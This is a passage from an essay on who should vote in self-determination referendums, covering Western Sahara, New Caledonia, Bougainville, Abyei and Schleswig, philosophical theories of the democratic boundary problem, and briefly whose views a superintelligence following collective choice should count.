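It would also require someone to decide who is a Sahrawi, the work that the UN abandoned in 2000. The youngest people on the provisional list are now about 50. Their children and grandchildren would have to qualify through them, and the commission never heard the appeals of people like Ahmed. Human Rights Watch argued in March 2026 that displaced people have a right to return, as do any descendants who have kept appropriate links to the territory. That test is for return rather than voting, but any new roll would need something like it for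 people born in the camps.

### The end of the mission

Talks in 2026 brought no agreement. On 30 October the Security Council voted on two drafts to renew the mission's mandate, and both failed. Eleven members supported the American draft, which would have confirmed the UN's preference for Morocco's plan and reduced the mission, but Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed extending the mandate for a year without changes. Its draft needed nine votes and received three, with one against and eleven abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026).

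The mission began to close on 1 November, 35 years after the UN created it. Morocco welcomed the decision and Polisario expressed concern, according to Reuters' *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026).

Morocco and Polisario still disagree as much about who should vote as they did in 2007. Morocco's plan would consult the populations concerned, which by Morocco's earlier account include everyone who lives in the territory. Polisario wants a UN-supervised referendum and regards self-determination as the exclusive right of the Sahrawi people, wherever they live. The territory remains on the UN's list of colonies, but with the mission gone, no UN body is responsible for organising a vote there. The Identification Commission's records survive, and before it closed, its staff scanned the files of all 244,643 people who had applied to vote.

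## When the choice of voters decides the result

Of the four main cases, only Western Sahara held no vote, yet its eligibility rule looks much like those of the other three.

| | Schleswig, northern zone, 1920 | New Caledonia, 2018–2021 | Bougainville, 2019 | Western Sahara, planned for 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying tie | Birth, long domicile or expulsion | Eight routes, including customary status, birth and long residence | Six months' residence or, for non-residents, a tie to a clan lineage | Five criteria, including the 1974 census, a father's birthplace and tribal membership |
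| Reference date | 1900, for residents born elsewhere | End of 1994, for migrants relying on residence | None | 1974 |
| Absent people | Could vote if they came back | No vote if registered elsewhere | Could vote outside Bougainville | Could apply, including refugees |
| Proof | Documents, for out-voters | Automatic for most, documents for migrants | A witnessed form, for non-residents | An interview, with testimony from two sheikhs |
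| Appeals | Public display of the roll | Courts | Returning officer, then district court | About 134,000 filed, none heard |
| Authority that compiled the roll | Committees in each commune | Local commissions chaired by judges | Independent referendum commission | UN Identification Commission |
| Who set the rule | The Allies, by treaty | French and local politicians, then the French parliament | The two governments, by agreement and law | The UN Secretary-General, after both sides had accepted the census as a basis |
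| Did both sides accept the result? | Yes, though many Germans resented the border | The first two times, but the FLNKS rejects the third | Both recognise it, but the national parliament refused independence | No vote took place |

No single row explains why Western Sahara's vote failed. Schleswig also had an old reference date and let absent natives vote, and New Caledonia's rule was more complicated. Western Sahara's most unusual entry is on proof. Theofilopoulou blames the paired testimony of sheikhs more than anything else for the interruptions. She thinks the UN had fair warning, because it had seen how differently the two sides' sheikhs behaved at a meeting it organised in 1990. But the procedure does not explain why the two sides wanted to stop the work, which depends on how many extra voters it would have taken to change the result.

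### The condition for a reversal

Suppose that a territory has *N* undisputed voters and that a share *s* of them, more than half, favours one option. That option is then *N*(*s* − ½) votes above the half-way mark. Now add *D* disputed voters, of whom a share *d* favours the same option. They bring it *Dd* votes but raise the half-way mark by *D*/2, so its position changes by *D*(*d* − ½). It loses its majority when

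*D*(½ − *d*) > *N*(*s* − ½).

If *d* is one half or more, no number of disputed voters can reverse the result. If *d* is zero, the whole group votes the other way, and it must be larger than the option's lead of 2*N*(*s* − ½) votes to reverse the result. On the invented island, the condition gives the same threshold of 125 settlers as before. The formula includes only people who vote, so a group with low turnout matters less than its size on the roll suggests.

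The table applies this condition to the votes that took place.

| Vote | Undisputed voters | Disputed group | What a reversal required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Schleswig, whole zone | 59,900 for Denmark, 16,500 for Germany | About 24,000 out-voters, 63% for Denmark | More than 43,400 out-voters, all for Germany |
| Northern Schleswig, towns only | 9,916 for Denmark, 8,852 for Germany | 7,096 out-voters, 37% for Denmark | More than about 4,200 out-voters with the same opinions |
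| New Caledonia, 2018 | 78,734 No, 60,199 Yes | About 35,000 excluded residents | More than 76% of them voting Yes |
| New Caledonia, 2020 | 81,503 No, 71,533 Yes | About 34,000 excluded residents | More than 64% of them voting Yes |
| Bougainville, 2019 | At least 164,213 for independence, 3,043 for greater autonomy | 12,715 non-residents | More than 161,000 non-residents, all for greater autonomy |

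Out-voters decided the result only in the towns of Schleswig. To do so, they had to shift the Danish total by 532 votes relative to half the vote, and they shifted it by 896. Across the whole zone, out-voters mostly voted for Denmark, so no number of them could have taken away its majority.

New Caledonia excluded a large group of residents whom loyalists expected to vote No, but No won without them. The restricted roll therefore helped the independence side, but not enough to change the winner. If all 34,000 excluded residents had voted in 2020 and four in five had chosen No, the No share would have been 58 percent instead of 53, and independence supporters would have had less reason to think they could win the next referendum. A stricter roll could have changed the winner, because removing 10,000 No voters, about 5.5 percent of the names on the 2020 roll, would have given independence a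 majority of a few dozen votes.

For Western Sahara, the vote shares in the formula have to be assumed. Suppose that 80 percent of the 86,386 people on the provisional list would have voted for independence, but only 10 percent of successful appellants would have. Reversing the result would then have taken 86,386 × 0.3 / 0.4, or about 64,800, successful appeals. That is 58 percent of the people the commission had rejected, which seems out of reach given how few applicants it had accepted from the contested groupings. But if independence had only 60 percent support on the list, about 21,600 successful appeals would have been enough, or roughly one rejected applicant in five. Nobody had measured opinion on the list, and half of the people on it may have been living under Moroccan control, so both sides could believe that the appeals would decide the vote.

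### Why parties fight over a roll

Parties are likely to fight hardest over the voter roll when the disputed group is large, its vote is predictably one-sided and the choice is final. The group's effect on the result grows with its size and with how one-sidedly it votes, so a party has little to gain from adding 100,000 people who are evenly divided or whose opinions it cannot guess. A party that can try again in two years also loses less by accepting an unfavourable roll.

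Western Sahara met all three conditions. In Bougainville, the disputed group was small and the vote did not bind parliament, and there was almost no dispute over who could vote. In New Caledonia, the excluded residents were numerous and their votes were predictable, but the Nouméa Accord allowed three referendums, and both camps accepted the first two results. The third vote caused a lasting dispute over its date. The worst violence came in 2024 over the provincial roll, which would have shaped every later decision about the territory's status.

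Schleswig fits this pattern less well. The newcomers whom the reference date excluded were a large and predictable group, and the border was meant to be permanent, yet Germany only protested. It had just lost a war and could not have stopped the vote. Morocco could stop the vote in Western Sahara because it had an army in the territory and a seat at every interview. A dispute over the roll can therefore prevent a vote only if the party that expects to lose also has some power to hold it up.

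Of the cases described so far, East Timor comes closest to a counterexample. Indonesia could have stopped the vote and the choice was final, yet it accepted a rule that excluded its own migrants. Laforest and Montigny's view that mutual consent matters most fits this case and Scotland's better than an explanation from numbers alone. But consent depends partly on the numbers. A government agrees to a roll more readily when it expects to win, as London did in 2012, or when it can accept losing, as Habibie apparently could.

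Lists of past referendums are a poor way to test these claims. The dataset of 602 sovereignty votes includes only votes that took place, so it omits the most damaging disputes, those that prevented a vote. A statistical study that used only such a list would underestimate how often eligibility disputes prevent referendums. A better sample would start from promised referendums, whether or not they were held, including the two promised to Abyei.

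### Abyei

Abyei is a small area on the border between Sudan and South Sudan. The Ngok Dinka live there all year. The Misseriya, nomadic herders from further north, bring their cattle to graze there in the dry season, from about November to May. The 2005 peace agreement that gave southern Sudan its independence referendum also promised Abyei a vote, planned for January 2011, on whether to join the south or stay in the north.

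The agreement gave the vote to the Ngok Dinka and "other Sudanese residing in the area". Small Arms Survey's *The Crisis in Abyei* (2013) describes the dispute that followed over who counted as a resident. The National Congress Party, which governed Sudan, insisted that the Misseriya were residents. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement (SPLM), which governed the south, said that seasonal migrants like the Misseriya were not. A referendum commission was supposed to define residence, but it was never formed because the National Congress Party vetoed every SPLM nominee.

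The Misseriya had a serious case for voting. Abyei's pasture was essential to them, and they feared losing it permanently behind an international border. They also had little say in the agreements, since Sudan's government and the SPLM were the only official parties when a tribunal in The Hague set the area's boundary in 2009. But the agreement expressly protected their traditional right to graze cattle and move across Abyei, as the Institute for Security Studies' *Referendum the Only Way to End the Abyei Conflict* points out, and it did not name them as voters.

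Letting Misseriya nomads vote in Abyei might not have changed the result. The Small Arms Survey estimates that about 110,000 Ngok Dinka fled Abyei in 2011, and UN peacekeepers estimated that 50,000 Misseriya migrants were there at the height of the 2013 season. Both figures include children. If adults made up the same proportion of both groups, everyone voted, all the Ngok Dinka chose the south (*s* = 1) and all the Misseriya chose Sudan (*d* = 0), the south would still have won with 69 percent. With this split, the Misseriya could reverse the result only if they outnumbered the Ngok Dinka.

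The SPLM's underlying fear was that Khartoum would move Misseriya into Abyei before the vote. Far more Misseriya live elsewhere than graze cattle in Abyei, and a loose definition of residence would have let the government bring them in to vote. Whoever can move people therefore has some control over the size of a disputed group, as Morocco did when it brought 40,000 people into Western Sahara in 1991. Admitting only Misseriya herders with a record of grazing in Abyei before 2005 might have been safe for the SPLM, though proving this would have been about as hard as proving membership of a Sahrawi subfraction.

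The number of Misseriya present also depended on the season. Early in 2013, when only about 20,000 Ngok Dinka had returned, a count of the people present would have included more than twice as many Misseriya as Ngok Dinka, but a count in the rainy season would have included almost no Misseriya.

Abyei meets the conditions for a fight over the voter roll. The disputed group was potentially very large, nobody doubted how it would vote, the choice was final and both sides could block the referendum. But the argument about nomads may have been partly a pretext for keeping land that Khartoum did not intend to risk. The 1972 agreement that ended Sudan's first civil war had already promised Abyei a referendum, and according to the Rift Valley Institute's *The Road Back from Abyei* (2011), Khartoum blocked it after oil was discovered in the area. Oil was a weaker motive by 2011, because the 2009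 ruling had put the important Heglig field outside Abyei. Still, a government that had already blocked one referendum there would probably have found another objection even if the residence rule had been clear.

In May 2011 Sudan's army invaded Abyei, and the UN sent Ethiopian peacekeepers. In September 2012 the African Union tried to settle the eligibility question by proposing a referendum in October 2013 for the Ngok Dinka and other Sudanese with a "permanent abode" in Abyei, under a commission whose chair it would appoint. To compensate the Misseriya, it guaranteed their migration rights and promised a shared economic zone. South Sudan accepted. Sudan refused, knowing that these voters would almost certainly choose to leave. The Ngok Dinka then held their own vote on 27 to 29 October 2013 and, as *What they're saying about Abyei* reports, chose South Sudan overwhelmingly. Neither government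 recognised the result.

No official referendum has followed. The Ngok Dinka administer the centre and south of the area but have not been able to return to the north, according to a later Small Arms Survey account. The United Nations' *Situation in Abyei* (2026), which covers the period to mid-April, reports that a UN envoy was still urging the two governments to resume talks on Abyei's final status and that Ngok Dinka chiefs had complained about the delay. Sudan's civil war has also made it unclear who represents the northern side. Misseriya civil society groups told the peacekeepers that they regarded the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, as their legitimate authorities.

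The latest dispute is about an ordinary election. South Sudan's election commission made Abyei one of the country's 102 constituencies, and in July Sudan's foreign ministry called this a violation of the 2005 and 2011 agreements (allAfrica, *Sudan Rejects Inclusion of Abyei in South Sudan's Electoral Constituencies*, 2026). South Sudan's foreign ministry rejected the objection and defended the right of Abyei's residents, including the Ngok Dinka, to take part (Atem, *South Sudan defends Abyei's participation in 2026 elections*, 2026). Groups from northern Abyei petitioned the UN against the plan on 16 November, and the election is now due on 11 February 2027 (Ncube, *Sudanese Groups Protest Abyei Election Plan*, 2026). Holding it in Abyei would treat the area as part of South Sudan without settling who its voters are.

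The two governments resumed formal talks through their joint security body in August, the first since January 2023. allAfrica's *Deadly Drone Strikes Mark 'New and Concerning' Threat, UN Peacekeeping Chief Warns* (2026) also reports that clashes around Abyei's main market on 15 September killed 124 people, and that drone strikes on 19 October killed at least 30.

### Agreeing the rule early

The obvious remedy is to settle the eligibility rule before anyone can predict how the disputed group will vote or how close the result will be. Bougainville did so eighteen years before its referendum. Uncertainty about the result can make even bitter opponents more flexible. Theofilopoulou believes that the UN missed its best chance of a compromise in Western Sahara soon after interviews resumed in late 1997, when both sides were nervous about the outcome.

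In many places, though, the two sides never get a chance to agree on who can vote before they know how people will vote. In Abyei in 2005, everyone knew how the Ngok Dinka and the Misseriya would vote, so the negotiators could agree only on the word "residing", which postponed the dispute over who qualified. An early agreement may also hide a disagreement. Both sides accepted the 1988 plan for Western Sahara with comments that, by Pérez de Cuéllar's account, were diametrically opposed. He kept the comments from the officials who drafted the detailed plan, and admitted in his memoirs that glossing over the differences might have been a mistake. An agreement made early enough to be fair can also be out of date by the time of the vote, as in New Caledonia, where people who arrived after 1994 generally could not vote.

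### Supermajorities

A winning threshold above 50 percent makes it harder for a disputed group to push through a change that the undisputed voters do not want, but easier for the group to block one that they do want. Suppose a share *s* of the *N* undisputed voters and a share *d* of the *D* disputed voters support the change. If it needs a share *q* of the vote to win, the disputed group can defeat it when *D*(*q* − *d*) > *N*(*s* − *q*). Raising *q* increases the left side and reduces the right, so it takes fewer disputed voters to block the change.

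Montenegro's 2006 referendum on leaving its union with Serbia shows how much voter eligibility can matter. The European Union had proposed a threshold of 55 percent, and independence won 55.5 percent, about 45,700 votes ahead of the other side but only about 2,000 above the threshold. Montenegrins who lived and were registered to vote in Serbia could not take part. If one in ten of them had supported independence and the rest had opposed it, about 57,000 of their votes would have defeated independence under simple majority rule, but about 4,500 would have been enough under the 55 percent rule.

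A supermajority requirement also protects the existing arrangement. That may be reasonable when a region of a democratic state wants to secede, since leaving is hard to undo. In a colony, it would let the governing state keep control against the wishes of most voters. In Western Sahara, the two sides would not have agreed on which arrangement was the existing one.

### Counting by district

Counting by district, as Zone II in Schleswig did, limits a disputed group's effect on the result outside the places where its members live. With district counting, Tønder would probably have stayed in Germany. But a smaller district has fewer voters, so it takes fewer out-voters or settlers to reverse its result. Scattered local majorities also don't form a workable border, so someone has to adjust the line afterwards, as the commissioners tried to do in Upper Silesia.

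The parties may then argue over the territory's boundary instead of who can vote. In Abyei, experts drew a boundary in 2005, Khartoum rejected it, and fighting in 2008 displaced more than 60,000 people before the tribunal in The Hague redrew the boundary. Some parties refuse any division of the territory, as Morocco's king did.

### More than two options

With a third option, such as autonomy, the parties have less to lose and less reason to fight over the voter roll. Pérez de Cuéllar seems to have thought so. While preparing a plan that offered only independence or integration, he was trying to persuade King Hassan that autonomy would be better, and the king at first responded positively.

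When a ballot has more than two options, it is difficult to decide how to count the votes. In Newfoundland in 1948, self-government led the first round of a three-way vote with about 45 percent but lost the run-off to union with Canada, which won 52 percent. A group whose eligibility is disputed could affect such a vote twice, first by deciding which options reach the run-off and then by deciding between them. Morocco's 2003 complaint about vote-splitting would have been a good objection to a ballot in which the largest share wins, with no run-off. A party may also refuse any ballot that includes the option it fears, whatever the other options are.

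### Testing the result against every plausible roll

The last remedy works without agreement on who should vote. The parties list the plausible rolls, from the narrowest to the widest, and everyone on the widest roll votes. Officials put the ballots of each disputed group in a separate box, as they did with the out-voters' ballots in the towns of Schleswig, and calculate the result for every roll. If the same option wins each time, the dispute about eligibility does not affect the outcome. The northern zone of Schleswig would have met this test, with a Danish majority of between 69 and 80 percent on each of the five rolls compared earlier. Bougainville would have met it easily. Election officials already do a simple version of this when they set aside doubtful ballots and check them only if there are enough to change the result.

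Someone has to decide which voter rolls are plausible before testing whether the result holds under all of them, and a party that expects to lose can propose an extreme roll to make the test fail. Putting each group's ballots in a separate box also reveals how the group voted, which can be dangerous for a small community if the other side wins. People who object to a group being on the roll may boycott a vote that lets its members cast ballots, even provisionally.

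The test also doesn't cover what should happen when different rolls produce different results. In Western Sahara, suppose again that 80 percent of the listed voters and 10 percent of the rejected applicants favoured independence. Independence would have won easily on the provisional list but received only about 40 percent if everyone the commission interviewed had voted. The parties would have needed to agree beforehand on a response, such as negotiating a division of powers or letting a court choose the roll. Without an agreement, the territory would stay with whoever already controlled it, which would give that party a strong incentive to make sure the rolls produced different results.

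## Arguments about who ought to vote

In 1956, when much of the British Empire was moving towards independence, the British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote that letting the people decide sounded reasonable but was ridiculous, because "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people". Practical remedies do not remove this difficulty, and philosophers have since tried to work out what would entitle someone to make that decision.

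### The boundary problem, step by step

The political theorist Frederick Whelan gave the boundary problem its standard treatment in a 1983 essay. As an argument, it runs like this:

1. Choosing an electorate is a political decision with large effects, so it needs democratic authority.
2. Only a vote can supply that authority.
3. Every vote needs an electorate that somebody has already chosen.
4. So each choice of electorate needs an earlier vote, with an electorate of its own, and the series never ends.
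5. A vote whose electorate lacks authority lacks it too, and so does every later vote that depends on it.

If all five steps of the argument hold, no vote has ever had democratic authority. Suppose New Caledonia's parties had agreed to settle the dispute over the frozen roll with a ballot. If every adult resident could vote in it, newcomers would help decide their own eligibility. If only people on the frozen roll could vote, newcomers would be excluded before anyone had decided that they should be. A preliminary ballot to choose between these two electorates would raise the same question.

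Whelan himself drew the milder conclusion that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about boundaries. He wrote that admitting this might moderate the "sometimes excessive claims" people make for democracy (quoted in Arrhenius 2004, *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*). Anyone who claims more for democratic theory has to reject one of the steps in the argument.

The Swedish philosopher Arrhenius rejects the claim that only a vote can supply authority. He distinguishes democracy as a method of deciding from democracy as an ideal, and draws an analogy with utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise well-being. Because calculating the effects of every act is unreliable, a utilitarian can follow simple rules day to day and still judge those rules by how much well-being they produce. Similarly, a democratic ideal could specify who ought to have influence over a decision, and we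 could judge a voter roll by how close it comes to that ideal, even if nobody voted for the roll. *Who Should Decide?*, a 2024 chapter on the same debate, questions the more basic assumption that democracy is an ultimate value. If it isn't, ending a war or repairing an injustice might also justify a choice of electorate.

A voter roll can be right even if no vote approved it, but that doesn't help much when people disagree about which roll is right or who fits the criteria. Morocco and Polisario both eventually accepted the five criteria for Western Sahara, but the process still broke down over how to apply them to individuals. Whoever applies a principle has power over the result, and no principle can determine who that will be.

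Other theorists accept that each vote needs an earlier vote to decide who can take part, but think the series can end. One proposal is to start with a vote of all humanity, which would exclude no person. Bauböck answers that even a world electorate has a boundary, since it leaves out other animals. I worry more about competence and fairness, because most people in a world vote on Western Sahara's roll would have no connection with the place. The series could also end if every plausible first electorate would choose the same roll. That was probably true in Bougainville, where few people objected to the rule, but in the serious disputes different electorates would choose different rolls.

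One can also argue that an unjust first electorate does not invalidate every later vote. In 1971 Swiss men voted by about two to one to let women vote in federal elections. That all-male electorate was plainly unjust, but few people think Swiss elections have been void ever since. Electorates can reform themselves, and most democracies got their present ones this way.

This answer is good for ordinary democracies but much weaker for a self-determination referendum, because it relies on later votes to correct the first. Swiss women could vote in the next election, but a person left off the roll for an independence vote may never get another chance, and a new border may then separate them from the people who could correct the exclusion.

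### Affected interests

If a vote cannot choose the electorate, the choice needs another basis, and philosophers have mainly defended four principles. The broadest is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

Arrhenius uses an example to argue that existing citizens are not always the right electorate. Suppose the US government wants to test a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere. It can do so in Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout to Mexicans. American voters choose the border. If existing citizens were always the right electorate, nothing about this decision would be undemocratic, which is hard to believe.

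The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle would give nearly everyone in the world a vote. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are, so choosing voters by a decision's actual effects is circular. Goodin concluded that the electorate should include everyone whose interests would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* defends this as the only coherent reading of the principle, and points out that the principle then can't be used to draw boundaries, which was its original purpose.

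A referendum at least has a fixed question, so one could count only the people its options would affect. For Western Sahara, that would still include Spanish fishing crews, Algerian taxpayers and farmers who use Moroccan phosphate. It is also unclear why they should all have equal votes. As the same article notes, if the right to take part depends on interests, people with more at stake might deserve more influence.

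The better objection is that having an interest in a decision does not normally entitle anyone to help make it. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, gives the example of job applicants. They may have more at stake than anyone on the selection committee, but they have no right to sit on it, though they can demand fair consideration. I think Miller is right, and I think the Mexicans in Arrhenius's example are owed protection from fallout whether or not they get a vote.

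### Subjection to the law

A narrower principle gives a say to everyone who is subject to a government's decisions. Its defenders disagree about whether being subject means having a legal duty to obey or facing force, though the two usually go together. On either view, the reason for the principle is that a government that can shape someone's whole life can also dominate them, and a vote gives them some protection.

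The legal philosopher Dimitrios Kyritsis argues, in the debate edited by Ziegler and colleagues, that on this principle residents have the strongest claim to vote in an independence referendum, whatever their citizenship. The new state will have power over residents from its first day, whereas natives living abroad can accept or refuse its citizenship. He calls that citizenship "some sort of premium membership" for them.

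The political theorist Arash Abizadeh interprets the principle much more broadly. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), he argues that border controls coerce the people they keep out as well as the people inside, so a state has to justify its border regime to both. Miller replies that closing one option to someone is not coercion if they still have enough others. This reply works for a Canadian who would like to live in Norway, but less well for refugees, who may have no acceptable alternative.

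Bauböck objects that the principle of giving a vote to everyone subject to a state favours existing borders. Algeria was legally part of France until 1962, so under this principle Algerians had a claim to equal French citizenship but none to independence. Miller similarly objects that the principle can be used to determine who should vote only once we know which government has power over which territory. Self-determination referendums are held to decide that question.

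### Membership of an existing people

Miller thinks we should ask which groups could govern themselves well, a view he began to set out in a 2009 article. He thinks most writers wrongly treat the boundary problem as a question about voters alone. It also involves where a body's decisions apply and what subjects it may decide, and changing any one of the three can change the right answer to the others.

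Miller judges a possible electorate by whether its members could be political equals and feel solidarity with each other. Equality requires a fairly stable group that makes many decisions together, so that people in the minority on one vote can be in the majority on others and most people win some of the time. Equality fails if the same majority always wins. Solidarity makes losers willing to obey laws they dislike and winners reluctant to pass laws that others would find intolerable. These tests often favour existing states, but they can support secession where one group permanently dominates another.

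On one view, the voters in a referendum would be the members of the group that could form a political unit, but it is hard to say who belongs to that group. Abizadeh (2012) argues in *On the Demos and its Kin* that a shared culture cannot fix the limits of a nation before politics begins, so people who want a firm line end up relying on ancestry. Something like this happened in Western Sahara, where Polisario and Morocco both spoke of one Sahrawi people but argued about tribal subfractions when they needed a test for membership.

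Miller leaves open whether a people needs a common identity beforehand or can develop solidarity by cooperating. If living and working together is enough, settlers and natives might become one people after a few decades; otherwise, they might never do so.

### A lasting stake

Bauböck thinks philosophers have confused three different claims. People whose interests a decision affects should get a hearing. People who live under a government should have equal protection of their rights and ways to challenge its decisions. Only people whose freedom and well-being depend on a community governing itself well, whom he calls stakeholders, have a claim to be its citizens. A foreign student can have the first two claims without the third.

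This seems to me the most useful of the four principles because it doesn't rely on the vote alone to settle everything. But it gives no simple rule for referendums, and Bauböck's own rule depends on why the vote is held. In an agreed vote, such as Scotland's, he wants the region's existing electorate to decide because only it already has democratic authority. He thinks adding future citizens would assume the result in advance. In a remedial vote, which a people holds because a state has abolished its self-government or violated its rights, the existing electorate may be a product of the abuse. He would then let the future citizens decide, including exiles where registering them is practical.

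Ziegler argues from Bauböck's own principle that a Scot abroad who would be a citizen of the new state has a lifelong interest in whether it exists, so it is odd to deny that she is a stakeholder in the vote that would create it. Bauböck can answer that she is a stakeholder in a state that does not exist yet, not in the region that is voting. That answer is consistent, but it makes her right to vote depend on how we describe the community.

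Bauböck also concedes that we have to know which borders are legitimate before we can say who has a stake inside them, and for this reason he calls the question of who should vote on independence "particularly perplexing." The stakeholder principle is therefore circular too. It requires a prior judgment about whether a people has been wronged, and the two sides in a remedial case will rarely agree on that.

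### Four people

Four hypothetical people show how the principles differ. Nadjat is a refugee's daughter who was born in an Algerian camp. Youssef is a Moroccan who moved to Laayoune in 1990 because of a government subsidy. His daughter Samira was born in Laayoune in 1998 and has always lived there. Hicham is a baker in Casablanca who has never visited Western Sahara. The table assumes that the vote is remedial, which Morocco would dispute.

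| Principle | Nadjat | Youssef | Samira | Hicham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected interests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subject to the territory's laws | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subject to force, including at its borders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the new state could keep him out |
| Member of a Sahrawi people | Yes | No | Only if living together makes a people | No |
| Member of a Moroccan people | Yes, on Morocco's view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
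| Lasting stake | Yes | Probably not | Probably | No |

The entries are my own applications of these philosophers' views, since none of them discusses the four cases. Bauböck does not say how long a settler counts as recent, so it is unclear whether his exception for recent settlers covers Youssef, who has now lived in Laayoune for 36 years.

Hicham could vote under three of the rows. Morocco has roughly 25 million adults, nearly 300 for every person on the UN's provisional list, so if people like him voted, the Sahrawis' wishes would not affect the result. Bauböck makes the same point about Scotland, where voters in the rest of the United Kingdom would have decided the result had they been included. He accepts that they had a real interest in it, because losing Scotland would have permanently changed their own politics.

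That argument shows that Scots would have had no effective right to decide if the whole UK had voted, but it does not prove that they had the right. A Moroccan nationalist can reply that the whole country should decide on its borders, and that counting only one region's votes assumes the region has the right to decide alone. I don't think philosophy alone can defeat this reply. In Western Sahara, the law on colonies defeats it by giving the right to the people of the territory. In Scotland, the British government's consent did. Where neither exists, as in Catalonia, a Spanish nationalist has a much better case.

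Nadjat qualifies under every principle except subjection to the territory's laws. Her exclusion under that principle counts against using it here. She lives outside the territory because an army took control of it, and if only residents may vote, an army can decide who votes by driving others out.

Kyritsis's point about premium membership does not apply to Nadjat either. He was thinking of Scots in London, who keep a citizenship and a home whatever the result. If integration with Morocco wins, Nadjat may have to choose between living in a camp and living under a government that her family fled, so she has at least as much at stake as anyone in Laayoune.

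It is harder to decide how many generations an exiled family's claim to vote should last. Bauböck objects to laws that pass citizenship down without limit to people born abroad, because they let outsiders outvote the people who live with the results. His objection is fair for the great-grandchildren of voluntary emigrants. But in a refugee camp, each new generation is born abroad because nobody has let the previous one return. I would let the family's claim last as long as its exile, until it has had a real chance to go back or has settled permanently elsewhere and taken citizenship there.

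### Settlers and the ban on transfer

Youssef's case depends partly on the law of war. Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids an occupying state to transfer parts of its own civilian population into the territory it occupies. The drafters had in mind the Second World War, when states moved their people into conquered land to colonise it. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the ban also covers measures to organise or encourage such moves, so a subsidy can violate it. In 1979 the UN General Assembly described Morocco's presence in Western Sahara as an occupation. Morocco rejects that description and regards people like Youssef as citizens who moved within their own country.

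The ban applies only to occupied territory, so it does not cover every government that has used migration to change a population. It did not apply to New Caledonia, which was French territory when Messmer recommended immigration there in 1972. For colonies, the General Assembly has adopted only a weaker text, a 1980 plan of action that asked states to prevent the systematic arrival of outside settlers.

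Article 49 also does not mention voting. It imposes a duty on the state, and a person who accepts a subsidised flat has not breached that duty. The claim that Morocco should not have moved Youssef there therefore does not by itself show that he should not vote.

The usual argument for excluding settlers is that nobody should profit from a wrong. A state that drives out one opponent and moves in one supporter changes the margin by two votes. If the settlers vote, the state gets the advantage that the ban on moving settlers into occupied territory was meant to prevent, and other governments learn that the method works. On this view exclusion is not a punishment, because a Moroccan settler, for example, loses no right that he had before he came and keeps his vote in Morocco.

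Defenders of the settlers answer that this treats a person as a tool of his government. Youssef may have moved because he was poor and there was work. He has paid rent, buried his parents and raised a child in Laayoune, and the new state would rule him for the rest of his life. If a vote is valuable because the state has power over the voter, he needs one as much as any native does. A referendum that excludes most of the inhabitants may also produce a state that most of them refuse to obey.

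The best reply to this is that an agreement can guarantee Youssef's residence, his property and the option of citizenship without giving him a vote on whether the country should exist. Polisario offered something similar in 2007. Such a guarantee would address most of the reasons to fear exclusion, provided that he can rely on it.

Residents who are allowed to vote on independence may still be denied automatic citizenship afterward, as happened in Latvia. The Soviet Union annexed Latvia in 1940, and hundreds of thousands of people moved there under Soviet rule. When Latvia voted on independence in March 1991, all permanent residents could take part. About three-quarters of voters chose independence, although ethnic Latvians were only about half of the population, so a large share of the others must have supported it. After independence, Latvia gave automatic citizenship only to people who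 had been citizens before the annexation and to their descendants. About 700,000 residents, many of them born in Latvia, did not qualify.

Both sides can use this case. It shows that settlers do not always vote for the state that sent them, which weakens the assumption that they are a bloc. It also shows that voting in the referendum did little to protect them afterwards. They lacked a guarantee of citizenship that the new parliament could not withdraw. I think such a guarantee, written into a treaty and supervised from outside, would be worth more to someone in Youssef's position than one vote among several hundred thousand. If it were offered, I would accept his exclusion from a remedial vote. Without it, the argument for excluding him is much weaker.

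### The settler's child

These arguments are not enough to exclude Samira. She did not accept a subsidy or cross a border, and the argument that she loses nothing she had before fails because she was born in Laayoune, the only home she has had. Excluding her because of how her father arrived would make political rights depend on parentage, which is what critics of ethnic electorates object to.

Samira's position resembles Nadjat's. Neither chose where she was born, and each would be excluded because of what a government did before her birth, when it expelled Nadjat's parents or transferred Samira's. Someone who says that Nadjat should not suffer for the expulsion will find it awkward to say that Samira should suffer for the transfer.

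The objection to letting settlers' children vote is that it rewards an occupying state for delaying the referendum. Each year of delay adds children who qualify, and the state that benefits is usually the one that can cause the delay. Morocco refused James Baker's plan for Western Sahara in 2004, and anyone born in Laayoune that year is now an adult. A rule that is fair to each child would, over two generations, give the occupier the territory. Refugees' children grow up too, but they have no government that can delay the vote until there are enough of them to win it.

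This is a serious objection, and I don't think it can be fully answered. Defenders of the exclusion can say that they are not blaming Samira, only refusing to let births achieve what the transfer was forbidden to achieve. But the same reasoning would exclude her children and grandchildren, since the state would always have an incentive to wait. At some point a rule meant to deter a government becomes a hereditary bar on people who have lived nowhere else. New Caledonia's referendum roll avoids this by admitting people born in the territory whose parents arrived too late to qualify.

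One compromise would admit children born in the territory before a deadline that both sides had accepted for the vote, but not those born later. The occupying state would gain nothing from further delay. In Western Sahara, someone born two years before the UN gave up its timetable would be on the roll, while someone born in Laayoune the year after the deadline would not, and could reasonably think this unfair. Another option is to count the votes of the locally born separately and require both groups to agree, but this would give each group a veto and so favour the occupying state.

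## Whom a superintelligence would consult

If developers learned to build a superintelligence that reliably did what they intended, they would still have to decide what it should do. One proposal is for it to follow humanity's collective choice rather than its developers' wishes. This would require an electorate, as an independence vote does, but the voters might not all be human.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, considers three reasons for such a design: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, many people may choose better than a few, and developers may prefer to leave moral questions to society. Baum finds that only the first holds, and only in a weaker form. The claim that many people choose better requires a standard of "better" that does not come from those people. Developers can't leave all the moral questions to society, because to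 set up the process they must decide whose views count, how to find out what those views are and how to combine them.

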